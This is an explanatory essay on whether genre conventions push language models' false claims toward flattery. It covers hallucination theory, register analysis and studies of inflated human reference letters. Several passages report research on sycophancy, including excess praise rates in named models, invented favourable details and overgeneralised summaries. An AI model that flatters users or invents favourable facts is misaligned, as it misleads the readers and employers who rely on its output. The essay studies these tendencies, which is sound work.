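# Do genre conventions push the false claims of language models toward flattery?

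## What it means for a false claim to lean one way

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing a text. It calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". "Right", "around" and "back" are all plausible, and the choice involves some chance, so the same request can produce different answers. During training, the program adjusts a very large set of numbers until its predictions fit the text it processes. It keeps no copies of that text, so it has no record to consult when it writes that a woman grew up in Leeds or won a prize in 1998, unless someone connects it to a search engine or gives it documents.

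Language models produce false details by the same procedure as true ones. *PatchLens* (2026), a project that explains to non-experts how these models work, makes this point in a quiz question. The sentence about the prize reads just as smoothly if there never was a prize.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts brought 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Their explanation compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting ready-made statements into valid and erroneous ones. In the simplest case they prove that

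err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?") is the same model's error rate when its probabilities are used to sort statements into valid and erroneous. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that look plausible, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text. For birthdays the subtracted terms are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern links a name to a date, so a model sorts birthday claims badly unless they appear often in its training text. When it sorts them badly, the formula implies that it will also generate errors, even if the training text contains none. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in that text, we should expect a base model (one trained only to predict text) to get at least 20% of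 birthdays wrong.

Later training often teaches a model to admit ignorance. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most popular tests for comparing models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance. A model's internal mechanisms can also produce false answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes circuitry in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. A familiar name switches this circuitry off. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, the circuitry may still switch off, and the model then invents a plausible answer. By artificially activating the "known answer" signal, the researchers got the model to say that Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it, plays chess.

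### Confabulation

False claims by language models are commonly called hallucinations. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) collects the reasons for preferring the word in its title, which does not suggest that a program perceives things or intends to deceive. In medicine, to confabulate is to produce a false memory without meaning to mislead anyone. For a language model, a confabulation is a fluent false or unsupported claim that the model states as fact to fill a gap. A claim is unsupported if the writer's source does not back it; it may be false or merely unrecorded. The definition in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, is similarly broad and includes output that diverges from the material in the request. Reference letters need a broad definition because the problem is often a detail that nobody supplied.

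Some researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly, but they disagree on its definition. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that initializes the program's random choices. For example, a model may name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one run and a wrong one on the next. This definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time because it learned a common misconception. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nearly reverses this. It uses "confabulation" for confident errors that persist through every rewording of the question the researchers try, and "semantic illusion" for errors that some rewording corrects.

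Either narrow sense would make it harder to study whether false claims lean one way, because an error's content can vary from run to run while its direction stays the same. Suppose ten runs of one request produce ten letters, each with a different invented award. The choice of award is arbitrary, since it changes with the random seed, but it is not arbitrary that the letters always invent an award and never a reprimand. Only the broad sense covers both the varying content and the consistent direction.

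Sui and colleagues define confabulation as an impulse to turn scanty information into a coherent story. In three collections of dialogue, they found that text marked as hallucinated scored higher for story-likeness than truthful text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were 0.620 against 0.518 in one collection and 0.655 against 0.638 in another. This is some reason to think that gaps in information tend to be filled with whatever suits the story. It is weaker evidence about models than it looks, because people wrote the responses in the first of these two collections.

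### Error rate and direction of error

The error rate is how often false or unsupported claims occur, whichever way they lean. The direction of error is whether a false claim makes its subject look better or worse, or a finding look more or less certain, than it really is. Research on hallucination has mostly reported the rate. In Kalai and colleagues' formula, err is the total probability of all erroneous outputs, regardless of direction. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and labelled 150 claims from them as true or false. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination and concluded that most measure a single error rate. They object that this rate mixes confident errors with admissions of uncertainty, but it also doesn't separate errors by direction.

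The direction of a false claim hardly matters for birthdays, since a wrong birthday doesn't flatter anyone. In their model of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that every possible answer is equally likely to be right. That is reasonable for dates, but much less so for what a teacher achieved in her eighth year at a school, because in some kinds of text that detail is nearly always a success.

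A little arithmetic keeps the two measures apart. In a text with T claims, let F be the number of false claims that favour the subject, H the number that harm the subject and N the number that do neither. Then

error rate = (F + H + N) / T  
lean = (F − H) / (F + H)

The lean runs from −1, where every non-neutral error harms the subject, to +1, where every such error favours the subject. Suppose an older model makes 20 false claims in 100, of which 8 favour the subject, 8 harm the subject and 4 are neutral. Its error rate is 20% and its lean is 0. Its successor makes 6 false claims in 100, of which 5 are favourable, none are harmful and 1 is neutral. The error rate has dropped to 6%, but the lean has risen to +1. Someone who reads a pile of job applications now sees fewer false claims, but they no longer cancel out. A developer could also remove the lean without changing the error rate, by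 training a model until it invented criticism as often as praise.

Some evidence suggests that a lean can persist even as models improve. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared the conclusions in model-written summaries with those in the original papers. With GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2 70B, the odds of a broad, unrestricted conclusion were about 2.6 times the odds for the original abstracts. With newer models, they were about 9 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models, old and new, did not differ significantly from the abstracts. The test measured only how broad the conclusions were, so it doesn't show whether the newer models made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

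### The person, the asker and the finding

"Flattery" is an imprecise word for the way false claims lean, because a false claim can favour the person the text describes, favour the person who asked for the text, or make a finding look stronger than it is.

Favouring the asker is called sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a framework for measuring it, treats social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's desired self-image. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) scores open praise by taking the amount in a response and subtracting the amount the situation warrants. The warranted amount depends on the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user, so warm congratulations on a simple sum suit a five-year-old but are excessive for an engineer. The paper reports excess praise in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4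 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by setting, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. The score counts any shortfall of praise as zero, so it measures only excess.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines a model as sycophantic when it affirms the user at the expense of independent judgement, whether or not it gets a fact wrong. A letter can therefore include excess praise that pleases the person who requested it without containing a factual error.

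The asker and the person described are often the same, as when a graduate has a model draft her own CV, but in a quarrel they are different people. One behaviour that *ELEPHANT* covers is moral sycophancy, in which a model sides with whoever is asking, even when both parties to a conflict ask in turn. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats this as the clearest case of excess, because nobody could favour both parties and keep a consistent moral view. If a landlord asks for an account of a tenant, pleasing the landlord may well mean criticising the tenant. A glowing reference letter that the candidate requested could reflect a lean toward the person described or toward the asker.

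In a report of findings, embellishment means added certainty, not praise. Peters and Chin-Yee coded three ways in which a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop the quantity, so that a result about 60% of the patients in a trial becomes a result about patients. It can change the past tense to the present, so that a result from one sample becomes a general claim. Or it can turn a description into advice, so that "patients improved" becomes "doctors should recommend the treatment". None of these requires a made-up fact. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a similar pattern in answers about heart treatment. Of 59 sets of errors that experts confirmed, 42.4% concerned numerical thresholds and 23.7% the strength or logic of a recommendation, while only 10.2% were invented attributions. Because a recommendation can come out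 too weak as well as too strong, a count by type doesn't show which way the errors lean.

Added certainty can badly harm the person a report describes. For example, stating more firmly that a surgeon is careless makes the report more impressive but harms the surgeon.

### Five facts about a schoolteacher

Ruth Calder is an invented chemistry teacher. A writer has five facts about her:

1. She taught at one school for eleven years.
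2. She ran a science club on Thursdays.
3. She speaks basic Spanish.
4. In the most recent year, 14 of her 20 examination pupils passed.
5. An inspector watched one of her lessons, in which several pupils were slow to start work.

Three genres, or recognised kinds of text with a shared purpose and expected contents, might turn these facts into the following sentences.

| Genre | Sentence | False addition | What it favours |
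|---|---|---|---|
| Reference letter | "Under Ms Calder's guidance, our Thursday science club won a regional prize." | The prize | The person, as a professional |
| Obituary | "Ruth bought the equipment for her Thursday science club out of her own pocket." | The gift | The person, as a character |
| Inspection report | "Pupils are routinely slow to start work in chemistry lessons." | "Routinely" | The strength of the finding |

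Each addition is plausible, and a reader without the list would probably not notice any of the three. The obituary is based on the same facts about Calder's working life as the letter, plus the fact that she has died. The letter's invention presents her as successful, and the obituary's presents her as generous. The report's invention is one adverb that makes a single lesson sound like a pattern, which strengthens the finding and makes Calder look worse.

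A search for additions would miss other distortions. If the letter shortens "basic Spanish" to "Spanish" in her list of skills, it overstates her ability. If it leaves out the inspector's visit, it gives a more favorable picture without saying anything false. Such omissions can mislead an employer as badly as an invented prize, but they are a matter of choosing what to include, which people who write references also do.

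### The question in its precise form

The sentences about Calder were invented to fit the idea that errors follow genre, and a real model might behave differently. It might add the prize to the letter, the obituary and the inspection report alike, which would be quite a strong lean toward praise but unrelated to genre. Or it might add a prize to one letter and a reprimand to the next, in which case its errors would not lean either way.

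Errors follow genre only if their direction changes when the genre changes and the facts stay the same. A researcher can test this with a fixed-record experiment, in which the model receives a known set of facts so that anything it adds can be identified. The model writes many letters and many inspection reports from the same five facts, and the researcher scores each addition on whether it makes Calder look better or worse and whether it makes a finding more or less certain. If genre has the supposed effect, the letters should score higher than the reports for praise, and the reports higher for certainty. The clearest test would be a genre that exists to record fault, such as a formal complaint, where the additions should make her look worse.

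The model and the asker have to stay the same when the genre changes. Candidates tend to request letters and employers tend to request reports, so if the asker changed along with the genre, researchers could mistake sycophancy for an effect of genre. A difference in error rate between genres would not show that false claims lean one way. A letter has more room for anecdotes than a form with tick-boxes, so it may well contain more inventions of every sort. A difference in wording would not show it either, because each genre has its own register, the measurable mix of words and grammar typical of a situation of use, and a model can write "outstanding" without getting a fact wrong.

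Invented honours in biographies suggest that the genre pushes false claims toward flattery, but they have other possible explanations. The subjects are not a random sample. All 21 of Farquhar and colleagues' subjects were notable enough to have a Wikipedia page, and such people have often won awards. A model that fills a gap with the likeliest detail about such a person may produce an award in any genre, even a police report. The false award may also reflect a tendency to please the user, especially if the user is the biography's subject, or later training that made the model write warmly about everybody. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to see what the model adds when it writes about the same person, from the same facts, in a genre with no use for awards.

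## What register analysis says each genre demands

To test whether errors follow genre, we need an account of what each genre demands. That account has to come from human writing, because one based on letters that models wrote would explain the models' habits by those same habits. Linguists build such accounts either by counting grammatical features across many kinds of text or by dividing one kind of text into the steps its readers expect.

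### Counting grammar

Douglas Biber, an American linguist, developed multidimensional analysis in the 1980s to compare speech with writing. He first counted grammatical features by hand. Biber (2014) recalls in *Multi-Dimensional analysis* that his dissertation supervisor told him in 1983 about the Brown Corpus, an electronic collection of texts, and suggested that he use his programming skills on it. His dissertation used 41 features. His 1988 book, which most people regard as the first study of this kind, used 67, including past-tense verbs, contractions, questions and adjectives placed before a noun.

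A single feature reveals little about a text, because novels, news reports and witness statements all have plenty of past-tense verbs. Biber looked for features that occur together. He counted each feature in every text, then used factor analysis to group the features whose counts tend to rise and fall together. A feature's loading on a group is close to 1 if the feature follows the group closely. In one group from the 1988 study, past-tense verbs have a loading of 0.90, third-person pronouns 0.73, perfect verbs such as "had left" 0.48 and verbs of speaking 0.43, according to the University of Bamberg's *Dimensions of English*.

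Factor analysis produces groups of features without names, so researchers must use judgement to interpret them. Biber assumed that features occur together because they serve related purposes. Past-tense verbs, "she" and "they", and verbs such as "said" all help a writer tell what happened to other people, so he interpreted this group as a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative text. The most important dimension runs from involved to informational text. Involved text, such as a chat between friends, has many contractions, questions and uses of "I" and "you". Informational text has many nouns, long words, prepositions and adjectives before nouns. Four more dimensions concern explicit reference, overt persuasion, abstract content and the elaboration of information under time pressure.

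Finally, each text gets a score on each dimension. Nouns are far more common than, say, questions, and would swamp them in a simple sum, so the analyst first converts each count to a standard scale:

standardised count = (F − μ) / σ

Here F is how often the feature occurs per 1,000 words, μ is the average for the whole collection, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much texts differ from that average. In the textbook case study *Conversation and speech in American English*, which covers 125 texts, nouns ending in -tion, -ment, -ness or -ity average 23.77 per 1,000 words, with a standard deviation of 16.80. A text with 40.57 of them per 1,000 words would score (40.57 − 23.77) / 16.80 = +1.00 for that feature.

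The dimension score is the sum of the standardised counts for features at the positive end, minus the sum for features at the negative end. Four features mark explicit reference. In the case study's academic prose, their average standardised counts are −0.57 for relative clauses with words like "who", +0.53 for constructions like "with which", +0.51 for paired phrases like "economic and social" and +0.60 for the -tion and -ment nouns. Three kinds of adverb mark the opposite end, with −0.44 for adverbs of time, −0.43 for place and −0.51 for the rest. The score is therefore

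(−0.57 + 0.53 + 0.51 + 0.60) − (−0.44 − 0.43 − 0.51) = 1.07 + 1.38 = +2.45

More than half of this score comes from words that academic writers avoid, such as "here" and "yesterday," which make sense only to a reader who knows where and when the writer was. People use such words freely in conversation, which scores −6.63 on the same dimension.

Biber and Egbert (2024), in *Exploring Fictional Styles along Universal Dimensions of Register Variation*, chart the 1988 study's average scores for each register on the dimension from involved to informational. Face-to-face conversation scores about 35, personal letters about 20, professional letters just above −5, biographies between −10 and −15, academic prose about −15, and official documents slightly lower. Differences between registers account for 84.3% of the variation in these scores. The chart does not list reference letters, résumés or obituaries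 separately, so we have to guess their positions from the most similar registers.

None of these dimensions measures praise. In Biber's counts, "an outstanding teacher" and "an inadequate teacher" each contain one adjective before a noun. The dimensions are also a poor guide to certainty. Hedges, which are words or phrases that limit commitment to a claim, such as "maybe" or "almost", sit at the same end of the scale as emphatic words such as "extremely" and "totally". Both are associated with involved text because people use both when giving personal reactions. A text that becomes less involved may therefore have lost its hedges, its emphasis or both.

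### Moves, hedges and boosters

John Swales, a linguist who studied academic English, analysed texts by their purpose. In *Genre Analysis* (1990) he divided texts into moves, stretches of text that each serve a purpose the reader recognises. In his model of a research article's introduction, the writer establishes a territory by showing that the topic matters, establishes a niche by pointing out a gap in earlier work, and then occupies the niche by announcing the new study.

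The moves are in place before the writer has any facts to put in them. A researcher whose topic is of minor interest still has to say why it matters, and one whose field has no obvious gap still has to find one. This is probably the most useful idea in genre analysis for studying confabulation, because it identifies the places where a writer with nothing to report will still need something to say.

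In *Situating Evaluation and Authority*, Tuckley, Salgado and colleagues analysed 83 reference letters that college faculty and administrators wrote for candidates for a competitive postgraduate fellowship, and found five core moves. They were responding to a call by Swales for research on "occluded" genres, which outsiders rarely get to read. Language models also have limited access to these letters, because confidential letters seldom appear on the web. Much of what a model learns about them may therefore come from templates and advice pages, which describe no real candidate and offer flattering wording for every blank.

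Ken Hyland, another applied linguist, studied how academic writers show how strongly they commit to a claim. Besides hedges, they use boosters, which are words or phrases that strengthen commitment, such as "clearly" or "demonstrate". For *Stance and engagement* (2005), Hyland counted 14.5 hedges and 5.8 boosters per 1,000 words in 240 research articles from eight disciplines. On this evidence, the research article demands more caution than emphasis, and a model that follows the genre closely should hedge often.

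The words people use to hedge also depend on the genre. In *Conversation and speech in American English*, everyday hedges such as "sort of" and "maybe" have a standardised count of +1.08 in conversation and −0.14 in academic prose. The verbs "seem" and "appear" show the reverse pattern, with −0.05 in conversation and +0.40 in academic prose. A researcher who searched a report only for "maybe" might therefore miss its hedges and wrongly conclude that its writer was certain.

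### What the four genres ask for

The table sets out the conventions of four genres in which people commonly ask models to write.

| Genre | Expected contents | Evaluation the writer has to supply | Omissions that readers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography or obituary | Origins, education, career and family; in an obituary, also the death and the survivors | Why this life deserves an account | Several blank years, or a child who goes unmentioned |
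| Reference letter | How the writer knows the candidate, examples of the candidate's work, a prediction | Whether to appoint the candidate | Silence about a quality that the post requires |
| Résumé | Dated jobs, qualifications and skills | Almost none in words, since the choice of entries does the work | A gap between two dates |
| Research or consulting report | A question, a method, findings and their limits; for a client, also advice | How important and how certain the findings are | The size of the sample, or any recommendation |

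Biographies and obituaries cover mostly the same material in different tones. Obituaries appear soon after a death and relatives read them, so writers usually omit faults or mention them gently. Someone who buys a long biography of a politician also expects to read about the failures, and would distrust a book that left them out. If errors follow genre, invented details should lean further toward praise in obituaries than in full biographies. A model's short "biography" of a living professional is closer to the speaker notes in a conference programme, which the subjects often write themselves.

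The reference letter is the genre most plainly devoted to praise, yet letters written by people contain a good deal of doubt. *Telling by omission*, a 2015 corpus study by Albakry, examined 114 letters (about 46,000 words) supporting applications to a doctoral programme in English over three years. The letter writers used words such as "will" and "would" in consistent ways to hedge their predictions, and they had regular methods of softening information that might count against an applicant.

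The news report *Help That Hurts Women* gives figures from a study by the psychologist Mikki Hebl and colleagues, who looked for phrases in recommendation letters that raise doubt about an applicant. They found hedging in 20% of letters for women and 15% of letters for men, faint praise in 30% and 24%, and openly negative remarks in 14% and 10%. Most of the doubts concerned research output, not teaching. Each kind of doubt appeared in a minority of letters, but not a tiny one, so a model that wrote a hundred letters without one reservation would be more uniformly positive than the people it was imitating.

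Readers of letters also draw conclusions from what is left out. Penn State's *The Role of Criticism*, a guide for people who write references, describes omission as one of the strongest ways to criticise. Readers who suspect that the writer has left out something important assume that it is bad, and studies of medical recruitment suggest that doctors are especially alert to this. So a referee for Ruth Calder, the invented chemistry teacher, can't safely leave out her pupils' results. A referee who knows that 14 of 20 passed can give the figure. A model without the figure must either omit the results, which may damage her, or write about them without any facts to go on. What the genre expects of human referees doesn't show how far they exaggerate in such sentences.

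A résumé has even less room for doubt. It consists mostly of phrases without a subject or a full verb, such as "Thursday science club, 2015–2026", and a reader would find "arguably led a team" very odd. Writers usually limit a claim with a qualifier, such as the easily dropped "basic" in Calder's "basic Spanish". A résumé also needs continuous dates. Any invented job, even a modest one, would fill an empty year, so the pressure to fill a gap may produce different inventions from the pressure to impress.

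The conventions of reports conflict. Researchers hedge heavily, as Hyland's count shows, but they also have to persuade an editor or a client that the work matters. Promotion is easiest to see in the abstract, a summary of a few hundred words. In *Use of positive and negative words in scientific PubMed abstracts between 1974 and 2014* (2015), Vinkers, Tijdink and Otte searched a large medical database for 25 positive words, including "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". The share of abstracts that used them rose from 2.0% in 1974–80 to 17.5% in 2014. For 25 negative words, the share rose only from 1.3% to 3.2%. More novel research may explain some of the increase in positive words, but hardly all of it, and we can't tell from a word count how much is exaggeration.

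Training on recent abstracts exposes models to plenty of both promotion and caution. The overgeneralised summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee found went further than the original abstracts, so they did not simply reproduce the conventions of scientific writing. The conventions of consulting reports probably encourage more certainty than those of research articles. The client has paid for advice, and a report that ended with "the evidence is mixed" and no recommendation would look unfinished.

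These conventions make the previous section's prediction more specific. If the prediction holds, models will add favourable details to letters and obituaries, drop qualifiers and fill gaps in dates in résumés, and express more certainty in consulting reports. The prediction is less clear for research articles, because a model could follow the genre's conventions and still make claims that are either too strong or too weak.

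### How closely models reproduce registers

Genre could hardly steer models' errors if the models could not tell one register from another. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested this in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* by having 16 models continue human texts. The English material consisted of 500 samples of recent British writing, from journalism to romance fiction, and the Czech material of 676 samples (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025, *AI Brown and AI Koditex*). Each model received the first 500 words of a sample and continued the text. The rest of the sample, about 1,500 words in English, showed how the human author had continued.

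The researchers scored both continuations on Biber's six dimensions for English, or on eight comparable ones for Czech. Human texts also drift as they go on, so they measured each model's departure against that drift:

b = average of (human score − model score) / SE

SE is the standard error of the change between the two parts of the human texts, so a departure of 1 is as large as the uncertainty in that change. They combined each model's departures on all the dimensions into a single distance.

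In English, the models tended to differ from the human authors in the same ways. Most wrote more informational text, with more explicit reference and less abstract content. Explicit reference was the hardest dimension to match, while narrative was fairly easy. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is, had no systematic effect. The differences were much larger in Czech, where even the best result, from Claude 3 Opus, was a distance of nearly 40. Hardly any model exceeded that distance in English.

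Base models often came closer to human style than instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. The best match in English was the base version of Llama 3.1, which differed from human style about as much as the two parts of a human text differ from each other. The tuned version failed badly on some samples, and its continuations of these scored about −30 on the involved–informational dimension whatever the genre. That is far more informational than academic prose, which averaged about −15 in Biber's 1988 study. An older OpenAI base model, davinci-002, did well on explicit reference, where most others failed. No base model worked reliably in Czech, so the comparison is based on English.

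Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may come from the instruction that only the tuned models received, which told them to match the text's style and write at least five thousand words. The base models simply continued the text. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the long set of instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style under the short instruction.

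The effect of tuning may also depend on genre. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 with a version that continues text directly. On the involved–informational and narrative dimensions, the two differed mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in journalism and academic writing. They treat the second version as the base model, but OpenAI had tuned it too, so the study compares two kinds of tuned model. Style scores also can't show whether tuning changes the direction of errors.

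Continuing a text is a fairly easy test of register, because the model has 500 words to copy from. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* They described a situation and let the model work out the appropriate language, which is closer to what happens when someone asks for a reference letter. One prompt told the model it was taking part in a creative writing forum and gave it a story idea. Seven tuned open models each wrote 600 texts in each of five registers: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and news.

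Instead of comparing averages, Nieth and colleagues compared whole collections of texts, using all 67 of Biber's features. Their measure, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

MMD² = S(human, human) + S(model, model) − 2 · S(human, model)

where each S is the average similarity between texts from the two collections named. If the model's texts vary in the same way as the human ones, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the model's texts are all alike, S(model, model) goes up and so does the distance, even when their average looks human. Two human collections of 600 texts usually differed by no more than about 0.0025.

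Every model fell outside the human range in every register. Models from the Qwen family came closest in conversation, stories and news, and the Swiss model Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. Including up to three human examples in the prompt helped in some cases, but never enough to bring a model within the human range. In every register except conversation, the models' texts also tended to vary less than the human ones.

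All seven models used longer words than people did. With a few exceptions, they also used more nouns with endings like -tion and -ment, more clauses like "walking into the room", more adjectives before nouns and fewer past-tense verbs. Such nouns are one marker of explicit reference, so their increase fits the shift toward it that Milička and colleagues found. A letter about Calder in this style might well mention her "sustained commitment to the facilitation of scientific engagement", where a head teacher would write that she ran the science club.

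Using more adjectives gives a model more chances to write praise such as "outstanding", but the adjective count also includes words like "regional" and "weak". In one example from Milička and colleagues, GPT-4.5 continued a memoir about hope with the phrase "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope", while the human author continued in much plainer words. The model's phrase is inflated, but one example is slim evidence for a general tendency. Other results point the opposite way. In how-to articles and stories, human texts tended to score higher for overt persuasion than the models' texts. In Czech, most models moved toward the factual end of a dimension that runs from attitudinal to factual. Models share a style that differs from human writing, but these studies do not show that it is more flattering. Neither study tested reference letters or résumés, where flattery would be most likely to appear.

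They also measured style without checking facts. Milička and colleagues told the tuned models that their text need not be factually correct, and Nieth and colleagues warn that the texts closest to human style may not be accurate. A model could match the register of a reference letter perfectly while using only the five facts about Calder, but it could also change a fact without changing any of the scores. For example, "Fourteen of her pupils passed" and "Nineteen of her pupils passed" score the same on all of Biber's dimensions, since even the word lengths match.

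## How far people inflate reference letters and CVs

A language model that writes glowing references may only be doing what people do. Before attributing a model's flattering false claims to the genre, we need to know how strongly human-written letters and CVs favor their subjects, and whether that bias is in the opinions or the stated facts.

### How rarely letters contain criticism

American referees were once blunter than they are now. In *Some Historical Perspectives on Reference Inflation*, written for the American Association of University Professors, the historian Peter Stearns takes examples from two graduate theses of the mid-1930s. One referee wrote of a teacher, "His pupils are fairly well interested in their work, but never excel." Another reported that people had questioned a candidate's deportment. It's hard to say how typical these letters were, since thesis writers are likely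 to quote the memorable ones.

Stearns dates the change to the 1960s. The earliest count in the article is from a 1966 study of references for medical interns by the psychologist George Siskind, who found that only 6% contained specific criticism and 87% were resoundingly positive. Siskind suggested that the writers wanted to see the candidates as angels, wanted to describe them as angels whatever they saw, or wanted to deceive the reader. The second explanation is closest to an effect of genre, because someone who praises candidates regardless of what they are like is following a convention.

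Stearns also mentions a survey in which 6% of respondents agreed that they might include negative comments. That is a share of writers, not letters, and is unrelated to Siskind's 6%. Another figure, that only 7% of letters for college applicants give ratings of average or below, deserves less weight because it comes without a named study.

The most thorough recent reading of reference letters is *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations* (Bernstein, Macy and colleagues, 2022), from Cornell University and Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. It covers 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017 for candidates at the level of assistant professor, 1,161 for posts in particle physics and 1,045 for posts in psychology and sociology. Software counted the words, but a word count can't tell "brilliant" from "not brilliant", so the researchers also read every letter.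 They looked for remarks such as that a candidate had average talent, or had arrived with a weak background in science and then improved. They found fewer than six, all about men and all referring to the candidate's growth, and no letter said "not brilliant".

A member of the same team writes in The Conversation that only 1–2% of letters fall below the range from good to excellent, which would be roughly 22 to 44 of the 2,206. A lukewarm letter can fall below that range even if it contains no criticism.

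The article also reports two earlier counts. Anna Messner and Erika Shimahara read 763 letters for doctors seeking hospital residencies and found none that advised against the applicant or suggested another specialty. Kuheli Dutt and colleagues rated 1,224 letters for postdoctoral fellowships in the geosciences and placed 31 below "good". The article gives the rest as "over 98%", but 1,193 out of 1,224 is 97.5%.

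| Letters | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medical internships (Siskind, 1966) | Any specific criticism | 6% |
| Hospital residencies (Messner and Shimahara) | Advice against the applicant | 0 of 763 |
| Geoscience fellowships (Dutt and colleagues) | Overall tone below "good" | 31 of 1,224 |
| Physics and social science posts (Bernstein and colleagues) | Remarks about average talent or a weak start | Fewer than 6 in 2,206 |

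These results do not form a trend, because the fields and definitions differ, and a wider definition can produce a far higher count. Mikki Hebl and colleagues, whose figures appeared in the previous section, found doubt raisers in a sizeable minority of letters. Madera (2018) defines doubt raisers as phrases or statements that question an applicant's aptness for a job. "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid" is one, though many readers would call the letter that contains it positive. So it is fair to say that letters almost never recommend against a candidate, but they do sometimes express doubt.

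Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, a report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, analysed the largest of these collections, 6,366 letters for 2,227 new economists who applied to a US policy institution. They don't give a rate of criticism, but they counted "standout" words, such as "superb" and "outstanding", and "grindstone" words, which praise effort, such as "diligent" and "methodical". The average letter had 1,154 words, including nearly 13 standout words and 2.4 grindstone words.

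According to The Conversation, only 20–25% of letters describe the applicant as outstanding. That could be consistent with the frequent praise Hirtle and Kovner found, because their list of words includes "excellent" and "innovation", which can describe a paper or a method as easily as a person. A researcher who compares human and model letters by counting praise words should also expect to count some that don't describe the applicant.

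### Good candidates or generous referees?

Letters can lack criticism without being inflated, because weak candidates may never get one. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that applicants don't ask people who dislike them, and that many people refuse to write weak letters. *Letters of Recommendation* (1991), a review of 150 letters in psychology, recommends that writers either refuse or warn the applicant when the letter would be poor or neutral.

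Stearns calls the 7% figure a statistical improbability, but also notes that better students are more likely to seek recommendations, which makes the figure much less improbable. If only the better half of a class asked for references, honest referees would rate nobody below average, and a reader who saw only the letters would suspect them of lying.

Praise that conflicts with other praise or with a candidate's record is better evidence of inflation. Stearns says it is common for a referee to call each of three candidates "absolutely the best student I have ever had", which can be true of only one of them at any one time. Paul Kasambira, writing in 1984, complained of glorious letters that arrived alongside weak academic records. Neither observation gives a rate, but both suggest that selection doesn't fully explain the praise. It remains unclear how much of the praise is undeserved, because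 the studies that count words or assess tone have no independent measure of what each candidate deserved.

### Why candour harms the candidate

Once readers expect exaggeration, they discount for it, and the discount falls on honest and dishonest letters alike. Let q be the referee's honest opinion of a candidate on a ten-point scale, b the amount the referee adds, and b* the amount the reader expects referees to add. Then

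reader's estimate = q + b − b*

Suppose Ruth Calder, the invented chemistry teacher, has a head teacher who privately rates her at 6, and referees usually add 2 points. If the head writes a letter worth 8, the reader subtracts 2 and arrives at 6. If the head writes a letter worth 6, the reader arrives at 4, so the candid letter is more misleading than the inflated one. A referee who wants to give Calder an advantage has to add 3 points, and if enough referees do so, readers will learn to subtract 3.

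Adding the same amount of praise to every letter loses information only because the scale has a top. With 2 points added on a 10-point scale, candidates worth 8, 9 and 10 all receive letters worth 10, and the reader can no longer pick out the best. In 1988, two psychologists who looked at references for medical interns asked, "Where are the other 90%?" because the references placed so many applicants in the top tenth.

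People who read letters for a living similarly describe discounting praise. Andrew Flagel, then in charge of enrolment at Brandeis University, told Stearns's readers that anything short of a superlative letter from a college counsellor can suggest concerns about the student. According to The Conversation, accurately calling a candidate "average" ruins their chances when a committee wants the best candidate. An openly negative letter may not convince readers, because they wonder whether the writer has a personal grudge.

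Experiments confirm that referees choose their words for the effect they expect them to have on the reader. In *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) recruited over 1,000 academic economists and asked some of them to recommend an invented job candidate. Each recommender chose one of three ready-made letters, which emphasised ability, hard work or neither, and stated which letter would work best. The researchers then ran a paid version with over 2,000 people online. Most recommenders chose the letter they believed would maximise the candidate's chances. All the letters were favourable, so the experiments don't measure how far people will stretch the truth.

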